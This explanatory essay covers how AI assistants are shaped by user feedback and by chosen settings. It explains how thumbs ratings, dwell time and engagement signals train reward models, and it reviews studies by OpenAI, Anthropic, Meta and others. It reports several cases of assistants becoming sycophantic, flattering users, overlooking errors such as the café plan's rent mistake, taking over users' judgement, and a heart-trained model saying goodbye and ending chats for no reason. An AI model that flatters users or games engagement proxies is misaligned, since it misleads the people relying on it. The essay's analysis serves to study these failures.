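# Assistants That Learn from User Feedback and Assistants That Change Only by Chosen Settings

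## Two ways an assistant can come to suit its user

People want different answers from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a company can fit an assistant to its users in two ways. In implicit personalization, the company records what users do (which replies they rate, how long they read, whether they come back) and changes the assistant accordingly, without users choosing the change. The company can also offer an explicit setting, a control such as a tone preset, a slider or a box for written instructions, which users can change or ignore. Many products do both. ChatGPT has a menu of tones, and it also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons whose ratings OpenAI uses in training. In April 2025, those ratings helped make one model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

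Suppose a user who wants to open a café asks an assistant for comments on the business plan. The plan forecasts a profit of 15,000 pounds in the first year. The rent is 2,000 a month, but the user has entered 2,000 for the whole year. With the missing 22,000 included, the forecast is a loss of 7,000.

Past ratings have made one assistant encouraging. It praises the location and the menu and suggests a loyalty card, but doesn't mention the rent. The other assistant is blunt because this user once chose a preset called "Candid" in the settings, and it starts its reply with the rent.

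Candid is a real ChatGPT preset, introduced in late 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). It is milder than the assistant in the example. OpenAI describes it on its help page as "direct and encouraging", with clear callouts of risks and gaps. OpenAI also says there that a personality guides how ChatGPT communicates but does not change its abilities or safety rules. So a preset might move the rent to the top of the reply, but by OpenAI's description it would not help a model that fails to spot the mistake.

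### Three questions inside "implicit" and "explicit"

Calling the encouraging assistant "implicit" and the blunt one "explicit" blurs three separate questions: whether the user meant to send a signal, whether the user knew what the signal would change, and whether the change affects everyone's assistant, a group's, or one person's. The answer to one question doesn't always predict the answers to the others.

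| What the user does | Deliberate signal? | Does the user know what it will change? | Whose assistant changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the Candid preset | Yes | Broadly, from the description | That user's, in all chats |
| Types "be blunter" during a chat | Yes | Yes | That user's, at least for that chat |
| Clicks thumbs-up | Yes | Usually not | Potentially everyone's, in a later model |
| Leaves the conversation | Not as a signal | No | Depends on what the company does with the record |

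A rating is a user's deliberate judgement of one reply, whereas a company records behavioural signals, such as a user's departure, without asking for a judgement. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper about a small language model that learns from feedback on the job, uses a model to interpret the user's reaction and score the assistant's attempt from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right), or to mark the reaction as unclear. On one benchmark of customer-service conversations, the record includes whether the customer replied or "left the session". A customer who leaves may have got what they came for or given up, so the score is the model's interpretation of the departure rather than the customer's own judgement. This ambiguity is presumably why the model also sees the customer's last message and can choose "unclear".

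Whose assistant changes depends partly on engineering. When a company trains one model for all its users, whatever the model learns affects all of them. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes a narrower design, which trains a separate policy (the part that decides how to reply) for each persona, a written description of how the assistant should behave. In its multi-turn version, a simulated user's next message serves as feedback on the reply. Everyone who shared a persona would share its changes. A Candid preset affects only the account of the person who set it.

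### A thumbs-up is deliberate, but its effect is hidden

If the café owner clicks thumbs-up under the encouraging reply, the click is deliberate, but its effect is much harder for the owner to know.

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), a team of academic researchers and eBay staff, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found feedback tools in 32. In most of the products they examined, the interface gave no indication of what happens to feedback, such as whether it goes into training for all users or only updates the preferences of the person who gave it. Where a notice existed, it usually appeared after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and in some products the vote had already been sent. They picked products to learn about design rather than to measure how common each practice is, so "most"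 is only a rough count, and the market has changed since they took their screenshots in March 2025. But their sample leans towards large companies with legal and design staff, which ought to do this well.

It is even unclear what a click rates. When Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, the users disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to the text just generated or to the whole feature. The café owner may have liked the loyalty card and had no opinion about the tone.

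Companies' disclosures are mostly about data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers Claude's consumer products, says that Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. A thumbs-up handled this way can make the rater's own Claude more encouraging only by making everyone's Claude more encouraging. Neither page states which behaviour a click will strengthen.

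Users still seem to understand the general purpose of giving feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 76% of whom had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Among the 152 who had also written comments, the main motive was to contribute to AI development. Only 11% of that group had received any follow-up from OpenAI, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had addressed their reasons for writing. Users also couldn't revise a rating later, so the café owner who discovers the rent in March can't take back the thumbs-up from January. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that the survey drew on early adopters and paid panel members and doesn't represent a wider population. Still, it is consistent with the idea that users know they are contributing but not what they are contributing to.

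So a thumbs-up falls between the two poles. The user gives it deliberately, as when choosing the Candid preset, but its effect is hidden, as it is when someone else scores the user's departure.

### Where the distinction comes from

The mismatch is fairly new. Around 1970 the SMART search system popularized relevance feedback, in which a user marks some search results as relevant or not relevant and the system searches again. The usual method treats the query and each document as a list of word weights, and computes:

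new query = α × original query + β × average of the relevant documents − γ × average of the non-relevant documents

The constants α, β and γ set how heavily the system weights the marks relative to the original words. Someone who searches for "jaguar" and marks two pages about cars gets more pages about cars a moment later. The user gives the signal deliberately and sees its effect, and nobody else's search changes. Information-retrieval researchers count feedback as explicit only if users know that the system will interpret it as a judgement of relevance, so a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may not count if the interface never explains what the button is for.

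Marking results takes effort, and most people don't do it, so researchers began to infer people's judgements from their behaviour. *User Modeling for Information Access Based on Implicit Feedback* starts from earlier findings that reading time helped to predict which messages people liked on USENET, an early network of discussion groups. It examines whether the same is true of academic and professional articles, and whether acts of keeping a document, such as saving or printing it, improve the prediction. Recommender systems, which choose films or products for people, adopted such signals and often combined them across users, so that one person's behaviour began to change what another person saw. For example, if two people have bought the same ten books, the system offers each of them what the other bought next.

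Researchers in human-computer interaction came at the matter from the side of control. Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, call a system adaptive if it changes itself on the basis of its assumptions about the user's needs, and adaptable if the user changes it. They put five arrangements on a line between the two:

1. The system adapts itself and the user has no control.
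2. The system adapts itself but informs the user beforehand.
3. The system suggests adaptations and the user selects among them.
4. The user asks for a change, and the system supplies tools and carries it out.
5. The user starts the change and the system initiates nothing.

The encouraging assistant is at the first step. The Candid preset is around the fourth, since the user asks for the change but OpenAI wrote the presets and the model adapts its behavior. The middle steps matter because Oppermann (1994) found with a spreadsheet program that users accept adaptations if they can control the timing and content, even when they don't start every change themselves.

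Whether adaptable or adaptive software is better depends on whose goal it serves. For office programs, Oppermann and colleagues favour adaptable features, citing the risks of monitoring and of pressure on users to fit the developer's idea of them. For teaching software they lean towards adaptive features, because a student often can't judge their own understanding and shouldn't be able to overrule the tutor at will. The café owner is partly in the student's position, since someone who believes the rent is 2,000 a year has little reason to look for a blunter assistant. But this argument favours an adaptive assistant only if it adapts to improve the owner's understanding. An assistant that adapts to gain the owner's approval has a tutor's power over the owner but isn't designed to teach them.

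The spectrum from adaptive to adaptable systems describes who controls a change, but not whose system changes. This hardly mattered for software on a personal computer. But Oppermann and colleagues noted that a program on a shared laboratory machine without user profiles may adapt to whoever used it before, which they considered undesirable. A chat assistant trained on everyone's ratings adapts to other users in much the same way, on a far larger scale.

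### How feedback gets into a chat assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company's reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

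People can't read and rate every response that such training produces, so companies train a second model, called a reward model, to rate them. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe the standard method. The assistant writes two responses to one prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices to predict how a person would judge a new response. The company then uses those predictions to train the assistant. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the finished product can also serve as a source of reward.

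Companies combine several reward signals, and OpenAI stresses that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. In an invented example, a company scores each reply from 0 to 10 for correctness and for predicted user rating, then takes a weighted average. The encouraging reply to the café plan gets 4 for correctness and 9 for predicted rating, and the blunt one gets 9 and 5. If correctness carries 80% of the weight, the blunt reply scores higher, 8.2 to 5.0. If the weight on predicted ratings rises from 20% to 60%, the encouraging reply scores higher, 7.0 to 6.6. Training then pushes towards flattery, even though nobody at the company decided in favour of it.

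A company still has to choose which trained candidate to release, and it can use an A/B test to help decide. It gives different versions to random groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI does this with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. The test doesn't change the model, but it helps the company decide which version everyone gets next, based only on what the test measures. If café owners like the encouraging version and use it more, that version looks better, because the loss of 7,000 doesn't show up in anyone's accounts until a year later. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each candidate before launch, partly to catch what such tests miss.

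### Proxies and sycophancy

Ratings, predicted ratings and usage are measurable proxies for what the company presumably wants, which is a useful assistant. A proxy can be quite good and still fail once a company optimizes for it. In an ordinary model's replies, usefulness and ratings tend to go together, because people mark down answers that are obviously wrong or beside the point. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever raises the rating. Finding the rent error raises it if the owner is grateful, but praise raises it whether or not the plan has errors. As training makes praise more common, a larger share of the high-rated replies are rated highly because of praise, and ratings become less correlated with usefulness than they were in the earlier model's replies, where the company measured the correlation.

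How far ratings diverge from usefulness depends on what users can check. A programmer who runs the code knows at once whether it works, so ratings of code should stay closer to usefulness. The café owner still believes the rent figure when rating the reply, so they can't mark the assistant down for failing to mention the error. OpenAI likewise says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

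The typical result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when the assistant should correct or disagree with them. OpenAI's description of its April 2025 model also includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The problem continued after that model and isn't confined to one company. In a passage that the software developer Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of the conversations about spirituality in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic treated these two subjects as exceptions, so the rate varies a good deal with the topic. On both subjects, the person asking can do little to check the answer.

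A reply can be encouraging without being sycophantic, for example if it admires the café owner's menu and then points out that the rent is 22,000 short. Either kind of assistant can be flattering or frank. If enough users gave a thumbs-up to replies that caught their mistakes, training on those ratings would produce a franker assistant. Engadget reported that ChatGPT gained controls for warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025, so the café owner can now choose to turn both up before asking about the plan.

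## What ratings, reading time and return visits reveal about a user

The company behind the café owner's assistant can see that the owner clicked thumbs-up, spent forty seconds on the reply, sent three more messages and came back on Thursday, but it never sees the café's accounts. To learn from these records, it has to decide what each one means. The usual interpretations are right often enough to be useful, but each fails in predictable cases.

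### Five signals, and when they mean the opposite

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the easiest signal to interpret, because the user at least meant to judge something. Companies treat it as a judgment of the reply's quality. But users can't mark down a mistake they haven't noticed, and a café owner who felt sure of her figures might mark down a reply that caught an error in the rent.

Reading time, or dwell time, is usually the gap between a reply's appearance on the screen and the user's next action. A long gap counts as interest. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. But a long gap can also mean that the user is rereading a confusing paragraph or has gone to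 answer the door, and a short one can mean that the first line held the answer. Search engines have the same trouble with clicks, since someone who finds a pharmacy's opening hours on the results page clicks on nothing, just like someone who finds nothing useful. Longer replies also take longer to read, so a company that rewarded raw reading time would partly be rewarding length.

A long conversation can mean that the assistant keeps failing, even if a company takes it as a sign that the user finds the assistant worth talking to. A programmer who gets five wrong fixes sends six messages, but would have sent only one if the first fix had worked. Counting messages can also rank compulsive users among the most engaged. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a small group of users who consulted it compulsively, over 40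 to more than 300 exchanges. Some asked it whether to shower or eat first.

A reply can be useful even if the user then rephrases the question or writes "no, I meant". A user who asks how to pay less tax on a shop, learns that the term is "business rates relief" and asks again using that term has made progress. Scoring corrections as failures is worse for the company when the user's correction is wrong. If the café owner answers the blunt assistant with "No, the rent is 2,000 a year", the company marks down the only reply that found the error.

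Retention is the slowest signal and the hardest to produce by accident. The company checks whether a user is still active after, say, 30 days, and takes this to mean that the product was worth using. People tend to stop using things that don't help them, but a user may also leave satisfied after getting help with one wedding speech, or return to an unhelpful assistant because it's the only one their employer pays for. Retention also reflects the product as a whole. If a user returns after forty replies in a month, the company can't tell which reply brought them back, so retention is more useful for comparing two versions in an A/B test than for judging a reply.

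Combining signals resolves some of these cases. A user who spends a long time reading was probably confused if they then ask the same question in simpler words, but probably not if they reply "thanks, that's clear." No combination will reveal the rent error while the owner is unaware of it.

### Learning from positive signals alone

Many behavioural signals have no negative form. A user can copy a reply or save it, but there is no opposite of copying. The standard method for such data comes from recommender systems, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008). For each user and each item, the system has a number r that measures how much the user did with the item, such as how many times they watched a programme. The method turns r into two quantities:

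preference p = 1 if r is above 0, and 0 if r is 0

confidence c = 1 + αr

The constant α sets how fast the confidence c grows with use. The system gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, and predicts the preference p by multiplying the user's list by the item's list entry by entry and adding the results. It adjusts the lists to minimize the sum of c × (p − prediction)² over all pairs of users and items, plus a penalty that keeps the numbers from growing too large. Users who did similar things end up with similar lists, so the system can predict a user's preference for an item they have never seen.

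For an assistant, the items could be kinds of reply, and r could be the number of times a user copied one. If α is 40, a user who has copied five checklists has a preference of 1 for checklists, with a confidence of 201. One copied table gives a preference of 1 for tables, with a confidence of 41. The user has never copied a long explanation, so the preference for those is 0, with a confidence of only 1. The system therefore weights a wrong prediction about checklists 201 times as heavily as an equally wrong one about long explanations.

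Giving zeros a low weight is sensible because a zero is ambiguous. The user may dislike long explanations, may never have received one, or may have enjoyed one and had no reason to copy it. But zeros usually far outnumber other values, so even at a low weight, together they lower the predictions for anything people like without doing something the system records.

The method cannot represent dislike, because a larger r can only increase the system's confidence that the user likes the item. If a company uses reading time as r, five minutes of confusion count as stronger evidence of liking than one minute of easy reading. The company can add thumbs-down votes separately, but the users who vote may not be representative of all users.

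### Who rates, and who never does

Suppose that 1,000 people compare two replies. Of these, 900 mildly prefer reply B, and each has a 0.1% chance of rating. The other 100 love reply A, and each has a 5% chance of rating. The company can expect 0.9 votes for B and 5 for A, so A gets about 85% of the votes even though only 10% of the users prefer it.

More data makes the count more precise but doesn't correct the imbalance. With a million users in the same proportions, the count would be about 900 to 5,000.

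The lopsided count may not be entirely a mistake. If 100 people love A and would each gain ten points from getting it, while 900 mildly prefer B and would each gain one point, then A is the better choice overall, by 1,000 points to 900. But whether people click also depends on habit, spare time and where the button is, so the company can't tell from the count how strongly they feel.

Statisticians correct for uneven response with inverse-propensity weighting. The company divides each vote by the user's propensity, which is the probability that they rate. A vote therefore counts 1,000 times if the user's propensity is 0.1% and 20 times if it is 5%. The expected totals become 900 for B and 100 for A, which are the true numbers.

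This works only if the company knows each user's propensity to rate, which it must estimate without knowing the missing opinions. If most people who prefer B use phones, and phone users seldom rate, the company can estimate a separate propensity for phone users and correct much of the bias. But if the two groups differ only in how they feel about the replies, the company sees only that 1,000 users cast about six votes. It then gives every vote the same weight, about 170, and A still wins with 85%.

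Correct weights can also make the estimate erratic. In this example, there is a 41% chance that none of the 900 people votes, in which case the estimated support for B is zero. If one of them votes, the estimate jumps to 1,000.

Weighting cannot correct for people who never rate. Their propensity to rate is zero, so their weight would be one divided by zero, and they have no votes to weight anyway. If 500 more users disliked both replies but never clicked, the vote counts would stay the same. The company can assume that these users resemble the ones who rate, or it can survey a random sample of users, which avoids the problem only if most of them answer.

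Sharma and colleagues caution that the thumbs ratings they studied come from a different mix of conversations than Claude's general traffic. They also suggest that as models improve, fewer people may leave ratings because of basic failures, so other kinds of conversations would make up more of the ratings. A company that compares this year's ratings with last year's could therefore mistake a change in who rates for a change in the assistant.

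### What people do and what they would endorse

Even a complete record of everyone's behaviour might not show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to the host of a party. When a guest eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away.

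Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and takes the forward-looking self's preferences to be what the user really wants. The forward-looking self decides whether to visit the platform. During the visit, each item gives it an average value v and costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that the user's interest continues. Once it runs out, the user would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of tempting the impulsive self to take one more. Those extra items cost W each and give nothing back. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The two phases of the visit add up to:

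expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't visit. The table shows the calculation for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length (items) | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
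| Harder still to stop | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A company that measures session length sees the same rise from five items to nine whether the user's benefit has gone up to 9 or down to 1. If it keeps making the content harder to stop, sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the company goes wrong even though it cares only about its users' benefit, because it can measure time but not benefit. Moreishness isn't always bad, though. In another of their examples, the content that is harder to stop is also more valuable, so session length and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge.

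In this model, return visits are better evidence than session length, because the forward-looking self decides whether to come back. But a return shows only that the user expects some benefit. In the third row of the table, the user keeps coming back for a benefit of 1 when the company could have offered 5. The model also assumes that users can estimate their benefit accurately, which the café owner who comes back on Thursday for more advice on the same plan can't do.

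Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about feeds of posts and videos. A chat gives the user's forward-looking self more chances to stop than a feed does, because the user has to type something to continue. An assistant is closer to a feed if it ends each reply with an offer, such as to draft a menu or design a logo, that the user can accept by typing "yes".

The model shows how a gap between behaviour and preference could arise, and Milli and colleagues measured one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and had them install a browser extension, which covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then viewed all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including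 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, users rated the tweets from the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the plain chronological list, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement ranking also picked tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so it was a success by that measure even though users rated its political tweets lower.

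Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences, and the result contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement ranking. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. An explicit setting is also a stated preference, so people may use settings to remove attacks on their own side and keep attacks on the other.

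The study covers one point in time and about twenty tweets per person, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. With so few tweets to choose from, it can't show what a whole service built on stated preferences would look like. It is better evidence that what people spend time on can differ from what those same people say they prefer, even on the same day.

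### What raters reward in assistants

A rating lies somewhere between behaviour and considered judgement. The user stops to judge, but usually within seconds and before acting on the advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The other two used written scenarios and a single reply. Across the experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and generally said they were more likely to come back after receiving them. In the live chats, that likelihood was 13% higher. People who had chatted with the approving version also felt 25%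 more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship than those who had chatted with the disapproving version.

According to the 2025 preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told the sycophantic assistant in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other assistant to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. They chose ambiguous conflicts on purpose, so some participants had presumably behaved quite well and had good reason to mark down an assistant that condemned them. The experiments had no neutral version, as the researchers acknowledge, so the 9% to 15% may partly measure a dislike of unfair criticism.

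The written scenarios largely avoid this objection. Reddit users had already judged the person in the story to be in the wrong, and the critical reply followed their reasoning, but participants still preferred the approving reply. Participants also didn't seem to notice the flattery. In the preprint, they were about as likely to call the assistant objective or fair when it took their side as when it didn't. Someone who gives a high rating to what they think is a neutral opinion isn't asking for flattery. However, the figures for return visits only record whether participants said they would come back, and nobody checked whether they did.

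Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because it uses real conversations and ratings but no random assignment. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the assistant, or act against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

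The researchers studied how users rated such conversations, using more than 500,000 from Claude's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. Where the text showed that harm had actually occurred, users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-ups than average. But conversations in which users had acted against their own values, or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, scored well below average and often contained regret. Some users who had sent a message written by Claude came back to the chat and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

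So ratings fell when users had noticed the harm. The café owner who clicks in January is in the same position as the users with false beliefs.

These figures compare different conversations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the risky part. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass the preference on. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt an assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick among them. The replies it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as replies chosen at random. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the reward model didn't reliably reduce the problem.

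*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether people simply reward flattery, using three datasets in which people choose between replies. A language model graded each reply from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit approval) and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The "agreeability gap" is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

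| Dataset | Who chooses | Chose more agreeable | Equal | Chose less agreeable | Gap, all claims (points) | Gap, invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers who imagine that they wrote the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on differing values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

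In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Much of the remaining preference for agreement was justified, because a reply that disputes a true statement is a bad reply. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap in favor of agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. These results count against the idea that raters generally like to be told they are right, whether or not they are.

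The last column is closer to the café owner's case because agreement there is a mistake. The three datasets differ in this column. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was stronger on invalid claims about morals and relationships than on valid facts. In Community Alignment, it disappeared or slightly reversed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference comes partly from what each project asks people to do. Chatbot Arena users pick the reply they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may have been thinking more about values.

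The exact numbers are uncertain. The study reports a gap for any category with more than 100 comparisons, so a difference of two or three points may be noise, though the difference between +23.4 and −2.3 is less likely to be. The two replies in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways. The grading model also makes mistakes, although it matched the majority of human judges on 275 of 299 test items.

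Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to what a company collects when it trains on thumbs-ups, since its voters are ordinary users who choose for themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found the strongest preference for unearned approval on moral questions there, which matches the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Cleaner data might not be enough to fix this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset rewards agreement because the users' claims are valid, a model can still learn that agreeing with the user is rewarded. A model that learned this from people who had their facts right would also agree with the café owner about the rent.

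## How feedback from many users changes an assistant for everyone

Once a company has decided what its users' reactions mean, it can use those reactions to train the assistant that all its users share. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta trained versions of Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot, to earn more heart emojis and measured what else changed.

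### Why Meta chose hearts

A Meta AI user can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Users do this for about one message in 1,000. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for how many prompts each user sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

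Their results are odds ratios. The odds of staying are the chance that a user stays divided by the chance that they leave. The last column below applies each ratio to a user who would otherwise have a 50% chance of staying.

| First-day signal | Odds ratio for a 10-point rise in the signal's rate | Chance of staying, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 51.9% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 51.2% |
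| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 48.2% |

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they had the strongest positive link. But the link is weak, because ten points is a huge difference in a signal that appears on 0.1% of messages. It is also only a correlation. People who like a chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often, so the figures don't show that getting more hearts will help an assistant keep more users.

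### A reward model that predicts hearts

Han and colleagues then collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They labelled a reply 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not. Only about 1 in 1,000 ordinary replies had a heart, so they oversampled replies with hearts to make up 10% of the data. They used these examples to train a reward model, P[Love], which estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart.

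Almost all the zeros come from users who didn't react, so a correct answer that the user acted on usually gets the same label as a wrong one. P[Love] can still learn from how often different kinds of replies get hearts. If cheerful replies get hearts twice as often as dry ones, it will score cheerful replies higher. But the traits it learns to score highly may have little to do with whether a reply is good.

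Hearts are also given to single replies in unrelated conversations. The standard reward model is trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt, so any difference in preference must come from the replies. A heart might instead reflect the prompt, for example because the user was already saying thank you. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues removed one reply from each pair in a public dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a model trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging, but the labels in that dataset were all deliberate judgements, and none were inferred from a user not reacting.

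P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted reply higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also ran it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, using the same 10,000 prompts, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta saw in live tests.

However, it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

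### What happened when Meta trained on it

The researchers trained three candidates from a version of Llama 3, Meta's own language model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" version and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one, in which hearts still carried less than a quarter of the total weight.

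For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made replies like that one more likely. A penalty kept the model from becoming too different from its starting version. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
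| Change in heart rate, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version earned 28% more hearts than the baseline, but hearts were rare for both, at about 1,280 per million prompts compared with 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 19% to 37%. For the moderate version, it runs from less than 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one user may have sent dozens.

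The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. This would be expected if the reward model had learned about tone.

Han and colleagues report the loss in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. The gap between two scores is more meaningful because, in the kind of reward model they used for helpfulness, it gives the odds that an annotator would prefer one reply to the other. If the published scores are on that scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate version. The loss on a typical reply is therefore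 modest, but it affects everyone who uses the assistant, including people who have never given a heart.

The goodbyes are a clearer example of how training on reactions can go wrong. Users often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. Users gave these hearts because the conversation had gone well, but training rewarded the goodbye itself. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

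But the goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" kept receiving hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by about 2%. Most of the gain presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to call a fault because some users of a companionship feature may really have preferred it.

Han and colleagues suggest giving credit for hearts only if a reply also has a high helpfulness score. In their experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently wasn't scoring the replies in which a goodbye raised the reward. They also report the live test in hearts rather than retention, even though a main reason they chose hearts was the link with retention.

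### Chai and the reward for longer conversations

A company that rewards hearts may get an assistant that ends conversations too early, while rewarding long conversations should produce one that keeps them going too long. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, had already tried rewarding longer conversations two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled replies using what users did during ordinary chats. They tried counting a reply as good if the user continued the conversation, if the user didn't press the button for a new reply, or if the user gave it enough stars out of four.

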